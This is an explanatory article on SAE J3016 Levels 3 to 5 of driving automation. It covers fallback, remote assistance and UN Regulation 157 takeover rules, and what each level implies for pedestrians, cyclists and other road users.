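# SAE Levels 3 to 5 of Driving Automation and What They Mean for Other Road Users

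## What the SAE levels define

The SAE levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, classify how a person and a machine divide the work of driving a road vehicle. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the levels in a document called J3016. At Levels 3, 4 and 5, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving while it is engaged. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with seven experts and a review of documents, describes how the levels are used beyond engineering, by carmakers, policymakers, journalists and car buyers.

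A car with nobody in the driver's seat approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The company that runs it describes it as Level 4. This means that a system does all the driving, works only under conditions its maker has chosen, and should bring the car to a stop without human help if it cannot go on. The label does not specify those conditions or how well the system drives, nor does it imply that the driver's seat is empty. These points follow from the definitions of the levels, given here in the wording of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

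### The driving task and its limits

SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 chapter by J. A. Michon. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, including choosing a speed, checking mirrors and deciding to overtake. Operational effort is the split-second steering and braking corrections that a practised driver makes without thinking. The dynamic driving task includes only tactical and operational effort, so someone who enters an address in a robotaxi's app is not performing any of it.

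SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. speeding up and slowing down;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond;
4. carrying out the response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. "enhancing conspicuity via lighting, sounding the horn, signaling, gesturing, etc."

The sixth subtask, which includes signalling and gesturing, concerns people outside the vehicle most directly. Under this definition, a human driver who waves a pedestrian across is performing part of the driving task. An ADS performs the entire task, so it takes over that part along with the steering. But SAE does not specify how an ADS should signal or what should replace a wave of the hand. Signalling does not affect a feature's level either, and is included only because an ADS must perform the entire task.

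In a note on who counts as a driver, SAE briefly mentions signals from people outside the vehicle. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign is not driving the vehicles that obey, and neither is a motorist who flashes headlamps to invite another car to overtake. SAE treats these people as creating conditions to which the ADS responds.

Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. These can include road type, location, speed, weather, daylight and the presence of lane markings. SAE's examples include a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts by day from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away on a prescribed route. SAE expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor these limits and prevent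 operation outside them, though a momentary lapse in the conditions need not count as leaving the domain. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may use a digital map or the vehicle ahead to cross a short stretch where the lines are faded, and prompt a human to take over only if they stay faint for longer. A maker may also draw the domain more narrowly than the technology requires, for reasons of revenue or risk, so the domain's limits are not a reliable guide to where the system would start to fail.

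Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. Depending on the level, a person takes over the driving or stops the vehicle, or the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state meant to reduce crash risk when a trip cannot or should not continue.

Emergency braking is part of the driving task, not fallback. An ADS at Level 3, 4 or 5 must brake unaided for a child who runs into the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm, after the 2021 revision that handing the driving to a person in a time-critical situation "doesn't make sense", and that German law already reflected this.

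The phrase "minimal risk condition" also sounds more reassuring than its definition, which may mean parking on the shoulder or stopping in the current traffic lane, depending on the failure and the surroundings. SAE International separates both from a last resort called a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its path because a catastrophic fault has disabled the ADS or because the person who should have taken over at Level 3 did not respond. The vehicle, not the ADS, performs this stop, and SAE leaves it outside the classification.

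### Five questions, six levels

With these terms in place, five questions are enough to sort any feature.

A feature is at Level 0 if it neither steers nor controls speed on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a set speed without responding to anything outside the car. A system that performs one of the two tasks on a sustained basis is at Level 1.

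Does it do both at once? Then it is at least at Level 2.

A system that controls both steering and speed is at Level 2 if it handles only part of the work of detecting and responding to objects and events, and a person must watch the road and supervise. If it handles all of that work, it performs the entire driving task and is an automated driving system (ADS).

Does it also perform the fallback? An ADS that relies on a person for this, even some of the time, is at Level 3.

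A system that handles its own fallback is at Level 4 if it is limited to an operational design domain, and at Level 5 if it has no such limits.

| Level | SAE's name in 2021 | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
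| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The fallback-ready user at Level 3 does not have to watch the road but must respond to a request to intervene, which is the ADS's alert for a human to take over. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares the user to someone who notices a fire alarm without having been watching it. The user must also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds.

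A Level 4 feature must be guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when a clear shoulder is available, but they lack that guarantee. Wendling gave Brooke and Visnic the example of a failure on a bridge without shoulders. If a feature is not guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition there, it remains at Level 3, however well it performs elsewhere.

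Level 5, or "full" driving automation, requires a vehicle to drive only where and when a typically skilled human could reasonably do so, within one region of the world. In a white-out, on flooded roads or on glare ice, a Level 5 vehicle may pull over and wait. It may also be confined to a geographical area, but only for legal or commercial reasons. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that can drive on every road in the United States but is not allowed to cross into Canada or Mexico.

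A higher level also does not mean a harder driving task. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep out nearly everything unexpected. A Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology. For this reason, SAE International holds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must give both its level and its operational design domain.

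### Who assigns a level, and to what

A level describes the feature engaged at a given moment, and only loosely the car. One car may have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and a parking feature at Level 4. Its owner can also drive it with all of them off, at Level 0. A pedestrian could therefore encounter the same car at any of five levels. SAE recommends calling a vehicle "ADS-equipped" if it has an ADS and "ADS-operated" when an ADS is driving it. The distinction between feature and vehicle disappears only for vehicles designed to be driven solely by an ADS.

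The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International states that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify that level. For example, a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature might hold the same lane in the same traffic for an hour with no visible difference between them. They differ in whether the person in the seat is supposed to be watching, which no instrument on the road can measure.

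A feature therefore keeps its level even when it or its user fails to perform as intended. A Level 5 feature is still Level 5 if it meets one road it cannot handle. A fallback-ready user who falls asleep keeps that role, because the role depends on the feature's design, not on the person's conduct.

SAE International also classifies prototypes by their intended production design. Companies often test a future Level 4 system with a trained person at the wheel, who watches constantly and intervenes when needed. Such a prototype is still Level 4, not Level 2, even though a human is supervising it. A passer-by who sees someone alert behind the wheel may therefore be looking at a Level 4 vehicle that, for now, depends on that person's attention.

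The maker assigns a feature's level, but the feature must still meet SAE's definition. For example, under SAE's definition, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote human to perform the fallback is not Level 4, whatever its maker calls it. Outsiders can therefore dispute a label if they know the feature's design, but watching the car is usually not enough. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that a company passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and that competitors would probably expose it. Those are real deterrents, but they depend on someone discovering the mislabeling. J3016 is voluntary and does not provide for inspections.

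SAE also insists that the levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers are names, not ranks. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and manufacturers need not introduce the levels in sequence. SAE rules out fractional labels such as 2.5 or 4.7, so a Level 3 feature that can nearly always stop the vehicle safely is still Level 3. Wendling also rejected "Level 2-Plus", a name some suppliers use for their more capable driver-support products, saying "There are no in-betweens!" Kim and colleagues observe that people still treat the numbers as a ranking. SAE is partly responsible, since its own account of how it built the scheme refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels".

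The last commonly missed rule is that a level imposes no safety requirement. SAE International calls J3016 a convention, not a specification. Finding that a supposed Level 4 feature is actually Level 3 does not show that it is unsafe or non-compliant. A correct Level 4 label is also no evidence that the feature drives well.

### A level is not an empty seat

Public summaries of the levels are written for the person inside the car. SAE International's (2022) chart for a general audience describes what "the human in the driver's seat" has to do. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the American road safety regulator, condenses Levels 4 and 5 into "system drives, you ride". Both are sensible advice for a buyer, but they can give an onlooker the mistaken idea that a vehicle at the upper levels always has nobody at the wheel. Such a vehicle may have someone in the driver's seat, and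 an empty seat does not prove that a vehicle is operating at an upper level.

At Levels 3 to 5, a person in the driver's seat may not be driving. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user usually sits there and may be looking at a screen while the ADS drives. At Level 4, SAE describes a motorway feature whose user drives to the motorway, engages the system and drives again after the exit. While the system is engaged, that person sits behind a steering wheel but is by definition a passenger. The car will sound an alert as the exit approaches, but SAE does not count this as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on a response. If the passenger is asleep, the ADS performs the fallback and stops the car. The owner of a Level 5 car with a steering wheel could likewise sit in the driver's seat for a whole journey without driving.

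A car can move with nobody in the driver's seat at levels well below Level 4. SAE International describes a Level 2 parking feature whose user gets out, stands nearby and holds down a button on the key fob while the car moves itself into a space. If a dog runs into the car's path, the user releases the button and the car stops. The user is still the driver while standing on the pavement. A person can also steer a vehicle from a distant office over a wireless link, which SAE calls remote driving and does not count as automation.

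Since 2021, an empty driver's seat has also been possible at Level 3. Earlier editions restricted vehicles built only for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition allows such vehicles at Level 3 if a remote fallback-ready user can notice requests to intervene and evident vehicle failures, and can then drive the vehicle wirelessly in close to real time.

Wendling explained the consequence to Brooke and Visnic with an example in which a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane of a car with no one at the wheel. The car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in an operations centre. If that person steers it round with a joystick, the car is at Level 3, but if the person sends instructions and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance and the car is at Level 4. Someone on the pavement would see the same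 manoeuvre in both cases.

A driver's seat can therefore be empty or occupied at any level from 0 to 5. A pedestrian who sees an empty seat can tell that no one is driving from it, but not whether a machine or a remote human is driving, or who would take over in a failure.

### Revisions since 2014

In 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a study by Tom Gasser and colleagues on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The study set out five levels of automation, which SAE largely adopted. SAE changed the names, added a sixth level for full driving automation, and supplied supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition".

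SAE International first issued *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) in January 2014 as an information report, with detailed definitions only for the top three levels. The September 2016 revision (SAE International, 2016) was a recommended practice and defined all six levels in detail. The June 2018 revision added terms, made some corrections and gave longer explanations of what SAE International called "frequently misunderstood concepts". SAE later replaced "driving modes", the first issue's term, with "operational design domain" because it considered the older term too imprecise.

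SAE developed the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it introduced the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. Wendling counted this among the most difficult issues the two bodies had to settle. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), J3016 started as a common technical vocabulary, then expanded to cover the roles of humans, and eventually fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

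SAE has since revised the text again. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, keeps the numbers 0 to 5, the rule that a level belongs to the engaged feature, and the principle that roles follow from design, not performance. It adds a note stating that J3016 is not a safety standard. ISO's counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), remains in its first edition, although DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2023), a project entry from the German standards body, records a joint revision that began in August 2023.

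The most visible change is in the short descriptions, where phrases about what a human must do replace names such as "high driving automation". The phrases come with a warning that they are not the definitions. Level 3 is now described as involving "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and Level 4 as "automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The words "to mitigate risk" presumably allow for a motorway passenger who has to take the wheel at the exit to complete the journey, but not to keep the car safe.

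## What each level promises people outside the vehicle

J3016 defines what a vehicle's user must do. It gives no role to a cyclist in the next lane or a police officer at a junction, and it contains no direct promises to them. What they can expect depends on how the work is divided inside the vehicle. For example, if the person in the driver's seat has no duty to watch the road, a cyclist has no reason to assume that this person is looking out for bicycles.

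| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS |
| Who must answer a gesture | The driver | The ADS, until a human takes over | The ADS | The ADS |
| Who acts on a failure | The driver, at once | The fallback-ready user, after a request to intervene or an obvious fault | The ADS | The ADS |
| Where the vehicle may stop | Wherever the driver stops it; some features halt the car if the driver stops supervising | Wherever the user stops it after taking over; possibly in its lane if nobody responds | On the shoulder, at a depot or in its travel lane | As at Level 4 |
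| Who may be on board | A driver; nobody, if the driver operates the car from outside | A fallback-ready user in the driver's seat; passengers or nobody, if that user is remote | Passengers in any seat, or nobody | Passengers in any seat, or nobody |

The row on gestures is an inference, because SAE's list of driving subtasks has no separate entry for responding to them. But a raised hand is an event, and detecting and responding to events is the driver's job at Level 2 and the ADS's job from Level 3 up.

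An automated driving system (ADS) may not understand a hand signal even when it is responsible for driving. In one example from SAE International, a Level 3 car comes upon emergency crews who are directing motorway traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. The ADS issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat takes over. An officer who waves at such a car is therefore relying on a human, who may respond several seconds late. A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so it must interpret the signal, stop, or ask a remote human for advice.

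### Eye contact at Levels 2 and 3

Eye contact works between a pedestrian and an ordinary driver because the person who looks back is also the person who will brake. It still works at Level 2 because the driver, even with both hands off the wheel, must watch the road and step in when necessary. A driver who nods is still responsible for what the vehicle does next, but the nod is a weaker assurance than one from someone driving unaided because the driver must also keep the feature from pulling away.

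At Level 3, the person who nods to a pedestrian is not driving. Suppose a fallback-ready user looks up from a film, sees a person about to step into the road, and smiles. The ADS may not have detected that person, and the smile does not make the vehicle brake. The user could brake, however. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an international rule for approving Level 3 motorway systems, lets a user override the system by braking harder than it does, and a firm enough press also starts a handover. But a user with no duty to watch the road may not think to brake, and the pedestrian cannot see whether the user is pressing the pedal.

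Pedestrians can also make the opposite mistake. If the user is absorbed in a screen, a pedestrian may assume they have not been noticed, when the ADS may have detected them and begun to slow the vehicle. This error is much safer, because a pedestrian who waits loses only a few seconds.

Knowing which level is engaged would prevent both mistakes, but other road users cannot tell from the view through the windscreen or from the car's motion. Someone with their hands off the wheel may be using Level 2 or Level 3. BMW's hands-free Highway Assistant, a Level 2 feature, will reach 21 countries by the end of 2026, according to *BMW Hands-Free Driving Expands To 21 Countries And 360,000 Kilometers* (Boeriu, 2026). Someone looking down could be a Level 3 user who is doing nothing wrong, a Level 2 driver who is neglecting to supervise, or a driver using a phone in a car with no automation.

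### From the request to a standstill at Level 3

Regulation 157 gives figures for the "several seconds" that SAE allows for a takeover at Level 3. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as driving "instead of the driver on motorway-type roads". The takeover sequence is as follows.

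1. The system drives. The user may do something else but must stay belted, seated and available. The system checks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and needs at least two kinds of evidence from the past 30 seconds.
2. The system reaches something it must hand over. This may be a motorway exit it knew about from the start, an unplanned event such as roadworks, bad weather or an approaching emergency vehicle, or a fault. It issues a request to intervene, which the regulation calls a transition demand, with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. It also cuts off any film on the car's own screen.
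3. The system goes on driving. It may slow down but may not stop the car without a reason, such as an obstacle ahead. After 4 seconds at the latest, it steps up the warning and adds a physical cue if the car is moving.
4. If the user takes hold of the steering wheel and the system confirms that the user is attentive, for example from the direction of gaze, the user becomes the driver.
5. If the user does not respond, the system begins a stopping manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
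6. The car stops wherever the system judges the risk to be lowest. That may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it cannot reach anywhere better. The hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move off again without manual input.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 36 m every second. If it holds that speed for 10 seconds, it travels about 360 m, and braking at 4 m/s² then takes roughly another 9 seconds and 165 m. The total distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the initial speed, *t* the time before braking and *a* the braking rate. The figures below use *t* = 10 seconds and round distances to the nearest 5 m.

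| Speed | Distance during the wait | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 165 m | 35 m | 200 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 265 m | 85 m | 350 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 165 m | 525 m | 19 s |

Real distances will be shorter than these if the system slows during the wait, and greater if it waits longer or brakes more gently.

The request sounds inside the car, so the first sign for a driver behind may be the hazard and brake lights at step 5. At 130 km/h, a two-second gap is about 72 m. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car in front uses up 54 m of that gap and stops 18 m behind it. With a one-second gap, the same driver has to brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it.

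A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre. A fast motorway system may therefore be able to reach the shoulder, while a traffic-jam system may have to stop in its lane. The indicators replace the hazard lights during the lane change, so drivers behind would see hazard lights, then an indicator, then hazard lights again.

There are two exceptions to the ten-second pattern. After a severe failure of the system or the car, the stopping manoeuvre may begin immediately and the braking may be harder. When a user falls asleep, the process can take much longer. Thirty seconds may pass before the system classifies the user as unavailable, and it may give warnings for another 15 before it must issue the request. With the 10-second wait, the car may travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it starts to brake. This delay need not endanger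 anyone, because the ADS is still driving. A car with a sleeping person at the wheel may therefore be operating as the rules allow.

Even in a successful handover, the system checks where the user's eyes or head are pointing, not whether the user has understood the traffic. People nearby are then dealing with a human driver who may have been reading ten seconds earlier, and the car may look no different.

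The stop itself is a promise of the regulation, which makes it a condition of approval. The level alone does not include it.

### Which Level 3 cars are on the road

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The regulation allows a system to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. When the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must still avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only has to try to reduce the potential for a collision. The people on foot it is most likely to encounter are stranded motorists, road workers and police officers.

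Few cars have offered Level 3, and the best-known ones no longer do. Honda was first, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan in 2021 with a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced an option for Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h. By February 2026, according to heise's German news report *Autonomous Driving*, the only Level 3 cars on offer in Germany were the BMW 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz's S-Class and EQS, and both makers were moving away from Level 3.

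BMW's system was for motorways only. BMWBLOG, a site for BMW enthusiasts, reports that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C, and that BMW dropped it because demand was too weak to make it profitable. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) says Mercedes and BMW both dropped Level 3 because the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in few situations. The facelifted 7 Series still had no Level 3 option in November 2026, though Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) says development continues.

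Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only eyes-off system in private cars in the United States. Carscoops reported that it ran at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described it as temporarily scrapped. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class would instead have a driver-assistance system they call "Level 2++", while the company works on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Stellantis never sold an eyes-off system. It declared one ready in February 2025 and then shelved it, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on three carmakers' retreat from Level 3.

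Although Level 3 is no longer on the options list, cars whose owners bought it before 2026 still drive on German motorways, presumably with the feature working.

China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry cleared two electric saloons for public roads, Changan's Deepal SL03 in Chongqing and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S in Beijing. Both may use Level 3 only in congestion, without changing lanes, on highways and urban expressways, according to *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025). *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (Xinhua, 2025) puts the Changan's limit at 50 km/h, and *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment* (Monika, 2025) notes that it applies only on designated roads.

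These are pilots more than sales. Beijing issued its first special number plates to three Arcfox cars, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). Tarantas News' *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (2025) says the makers' own ride-hailing companies would run the vehicles. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reported that the ministry was still working on a second batch of approvals in October 2026. Volkswagen then held only a test permit, in Hefei, and hoped to deliver its first Level 3 functions in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. BYD's permit for speeds up to 120 km/h is also for testing, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

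Highways and urban expressways in China, like motorways in Europe, normally exclude people on foot. So a pedestrian at a city crossing in late 2026 is very unlikely to encounter a production car with Level 3 engaged. Pedestrians will encounter Level 2 more often. *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW plans to bring partial automation to city turns, intersections and roundabouts in 2027. In those cars the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, so a pedestrian who makes eye contact with them is still making it with the person responsible for driving.

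SAE's definition does not limit Level 3 to motorways, however. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists them as Regulation 185, covering vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks.

### Fallback and remote assistance at Level 4

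In a Level 4 vehicle, the ADS performs the fallback itself, without needing anyone to respond. A user can also trigger the fallback by asking the vehicle to stop. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle in a city centre that turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. In another example, a vehicle loses its main electrical supply, and the ADS uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition.

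Some of the vehicle's behavior during the fallback can look odd to people outside. The ADS may drive slowly or with limited steering, and may briefly operate outside its usual domain. If a passenger tries to take the wheel, the ADS may delay or refuse the handover because the maker has judged that a sudden change of driver would add risk.

The vehicle may also stop in a live lane. Reaching the shoulder requires steering, a reliable view to the side and rear, and a gap in the traffic. A vehicle that has lost a sensor may lack one of these, and some roads have no shoulder. Stopping in the lane can then be less dangerous, even though it leaves an obstacle for everyone behind.

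The definition of a minimal risk condition also covers only the risk of a crash. A vehicle can meet it while blocking a junction or holding up an ambulance, so "minimal risk" does not guarantee that the vehicle will keep out of the way.

Many stops involve no failure. The ADS may have met a situation it cannot manage without remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the ADS to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks.

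The assistant gives information or advice, which can include a new goal, but does not steer, brake or choose the destination. Even after the assistant instructs the ADS to drive over the bag, the ADS alone is responsible for noticing a child who runs after the bag.

SAE defines remote assistance as "event-driven", meaning that the assistant responds when a problem arises and need not watch the rest of the time. A pedestrian who waves at a moving robotaxi's cameras therefore can't assume that a person is watching.

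Nothing in the definition of Level 4 gives someone waiting to cross in front of a driverless car a way to tell why it has stopped, or whether a human is driving it remotely. The car may be giving way. It may be waiting for advice, and could move off when the advice arrives if the ADS detects no one in front of it. Or it may have failed and be unable to move until help comes. Help can come remotely. SAE describes a delivery vehicle that parks at the side of a campus road after a failure, and a remote driver who then brings it back to its yard over a wireless link. During that trip a human is driving, but the cab is still empty.

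Police and fire crews also need someone to talk to. SAE International lists dealing with them as the responsible agent as a function of a fleet operator, but J3016 does not require any operator to do it, so binding duties have to come from regulators. China's first compulsory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

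### What Level 5 would add

At Level 5 the division of work is the same as at Level 4, but the vehicle must cope with all conditions that SAE calls "driver-manageable". If a typically skilled human could reasonably drive down an unlit mountain road in heavy rain, a Level 5 vehicle must be able to do so too.

Level 5 extends where and when a vehicle can drive itself, but adds no promise about how it will behave around people outside it. On any street inside a Level 4 vehicle's domain, a pedestrian could not tell it from a Level 5 vehicle, and would not need to. The difference would show outside that domain, perhaps on a farm track or in snow, where the Level 4 vehicle should not be driving itself at all.

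No system in service in late 2026 meets this definition. The Level 3 features described above work only on certain roads, up to certain speeds, and in BMW's case only in dry and fairly mild weather. People sometimes take robotaxis for Level 5 because no one is at the wheel, but their operators design and run them for particular areas and conditions. SAE International warns that a vehicle built to drive itself on every trip is still not Level 5 if its design restricts where or when it can go.

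### What should people outside go by?

A person at the kerb usually has only a few seconds to decide whether to step out, and doesn't know the approaching vehicle's level of automation. One proposal is to teach the public the levels and make each vehicle's level clear. Another is to fit a blue-green marker lamp that shows when an ADS is driving. An external interface (eHMI) would go further, using lights, displays or sounds to signal what the vehicle is about to do. Others would add nothing, because they think people already judge vehicles by their speed, position, brake lights and indicators.

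## Whether the levels are the right basis for public expectations

Teaching the public the levels would be the easiest of these proposals to carry out, because carmakers, journalists and regulators already use the vocabulary. But it is only worth doing if someone who had learned the levels perfectly would know what to expect of an approaching car.

### The case for the levels

Under J3016, an engineer and an insurer who discuss Level 4 at least mean the same division of driving between person and vehicle. Before it, the same number could mean different things. In 2013 the American regulator NHTSA had its own scheme, whose top level, Level 4, covered any vehicle able to do all the safety-critical driving for a whole trip. SAE later split those vehicles between Level 4, where the conditions of use are limited, and Level 5, where they are not.

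SAE International (2021) gives four reasons for having a standard: to provide a shared shorthand for discussing driving automation, to clarify what a human driver must do while a system is engaged, to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, and to give engineers a framework for specifications.

For people outside the vehicle, the division of roles between driver and system matters most, and the most important line is between Levels 2 and 3. Regulators already rely on that line. The UN rule on driver control assistance systems cites Levels 3 to 5 of J3016 and says that only systems at those levels may let a driver disengage from driving.

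A feature's level under J3016 does not depend on whether it uses cameras or lidar, whether the vehicle has a steering wheel, or whether a family or a fleet owns the vehicle. This neutrality has let the vocabulary outlast several generations of technology. Eley and colleagues call J3016 a "learning device" for the people who build these systems, but they also describe a struggle to fit hybrid designs into it, because human and machine share the work in ways the scheme was not designed for.

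None of SAE's four reasons mentions pedestrians or cyclists, and SAE never offered the levels as a guide for them. This is a good defence of the standard against much of the criticism below, but it is also a reason not to teach the levels to pedestrians.

### Two Level 4 vehicles

Social scientists who study self-driving cars object that the levels sort vehicles by how much of the driving a machine does and group everything else, including the type of road, the weather, fences and other people, into a single category, the operational design domain.

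Take a campus shuttle that runs on a fenced track and a robotaxi that works in a city centre. Both are at Level 4.

The fence is people's main protection from the shuttle. Pedestrians have to stay on their side of it and board at the stops. If the maker designed the shuttle for an empty track, a student who climbs over to fetch a ball creates conditions the designers did not plan for. A careful maker will have fitted obstacle detection anyway, but the student cannot tell that from the shuttle's automation level.

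A robotaxi drives on unfenced streets where people cross in front of it all day, with or without the right of way. It has to detect a child between parked cars and interpret a road worker's raised hand. Pedestrians need only follow existing traffic law around it.

Suppose that people generalise from the Level 4 vehicle they know. Someone used to the shuttle might think that all Level 4 vehicles need to be kept away from people, and be needlessly nervous around robotaxis. Someone used to robotaxis might climb the shuttle's fence, expecting any Level 4 vehicle to stop for people, and could be killed.

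SAE's answer is its rule that an accurate description must give the operational design domain as well as the level. Nobody would confuse these two vehicles if both were stated. This is a fair answer to an engineer or a regulator, who can look up the domain. It helps a pedestrian much less, partly because nothing on the vehicle displays its domain, and partly because a domain describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in, not how it drives. From "city streets, day and night, no snow", a pedestrian could learn where to expect a robotaxi, but not how much room it leaves when it passes a cyclist.

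A numbered scheme does work for urban railways, which have four grades of automation. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has carried passengers without drivers since 1987. Passengers on the platform don't need to know the grades, because the track is closed and everyone knows what a train can and cannot do. Campus shuttles come close to meeting these conditions, but robotaxis do not.

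A manufacturer can also reach Level 4 by restricting its vehicles to easier conditions, which can include how other road users behave. If a company found that its vehicles worked well only where pedestrians kept to marked crossings, it could include that condition in the vehicles' operational design domain or press the city to enforce the use of crossings, and the vehicles would still be at Level 4.

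One alternative is to classify roads as well as vehicles. INFRAMIX, a European research project, proposed grading road sections by the support they give to automated vehicles, from ordinary roads with no digital support to roads that can guide individual vehicles. Manufacturers could use the grades to see where their systems will get good information. The grades would be of little use to pedestrians, because a road with excellent digital maps may still have no pavement.

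Critics also object that the numbering makes Level 5, a vehicle without limits, seem like the natural goal, even though SAE says the levels are not ranks. John Krafcik, then head of the robotaxi company Waymo, said in 2018 that he was not sure anyone would ever reach Level 5.

### When nobody answers the request

Human-factors researchers have raised a more technical objection to Level 3, about what happens if the fallback-ready user does not respond to a request to intervene. The objection can be expressed as a comparison of expected benefit.

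Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over in time, *a* the benefit if they do, *b* the benefit if the system brings the car to a controlled stop by itself, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody is driving. We can use these terms to compare three designs.

- **The system switches off after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has taken over.** The expected benefit is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.
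- **The user can refuse the request, for example because the traffic looks too difficult, and the system then stops the car.** If the user refuses with probability *v*, the expected benefit is *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*. The system still switches off if the user does nothing.
- **The system keeps driving until it has confirmed that the user is in control, and otherwise stops the car.** The expected benefit is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

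Being able to refuse adds *v*(*b* + *c*) to the first design. Keeping the system on until someone takes over adds (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is at least as much. The result does not depend on how good human drivers are at taking over, because *a* cancels out. If users miss one request in twenty, the first design leaves nobody driving in 50 of every 1,000 requests, and the third design does so in none.

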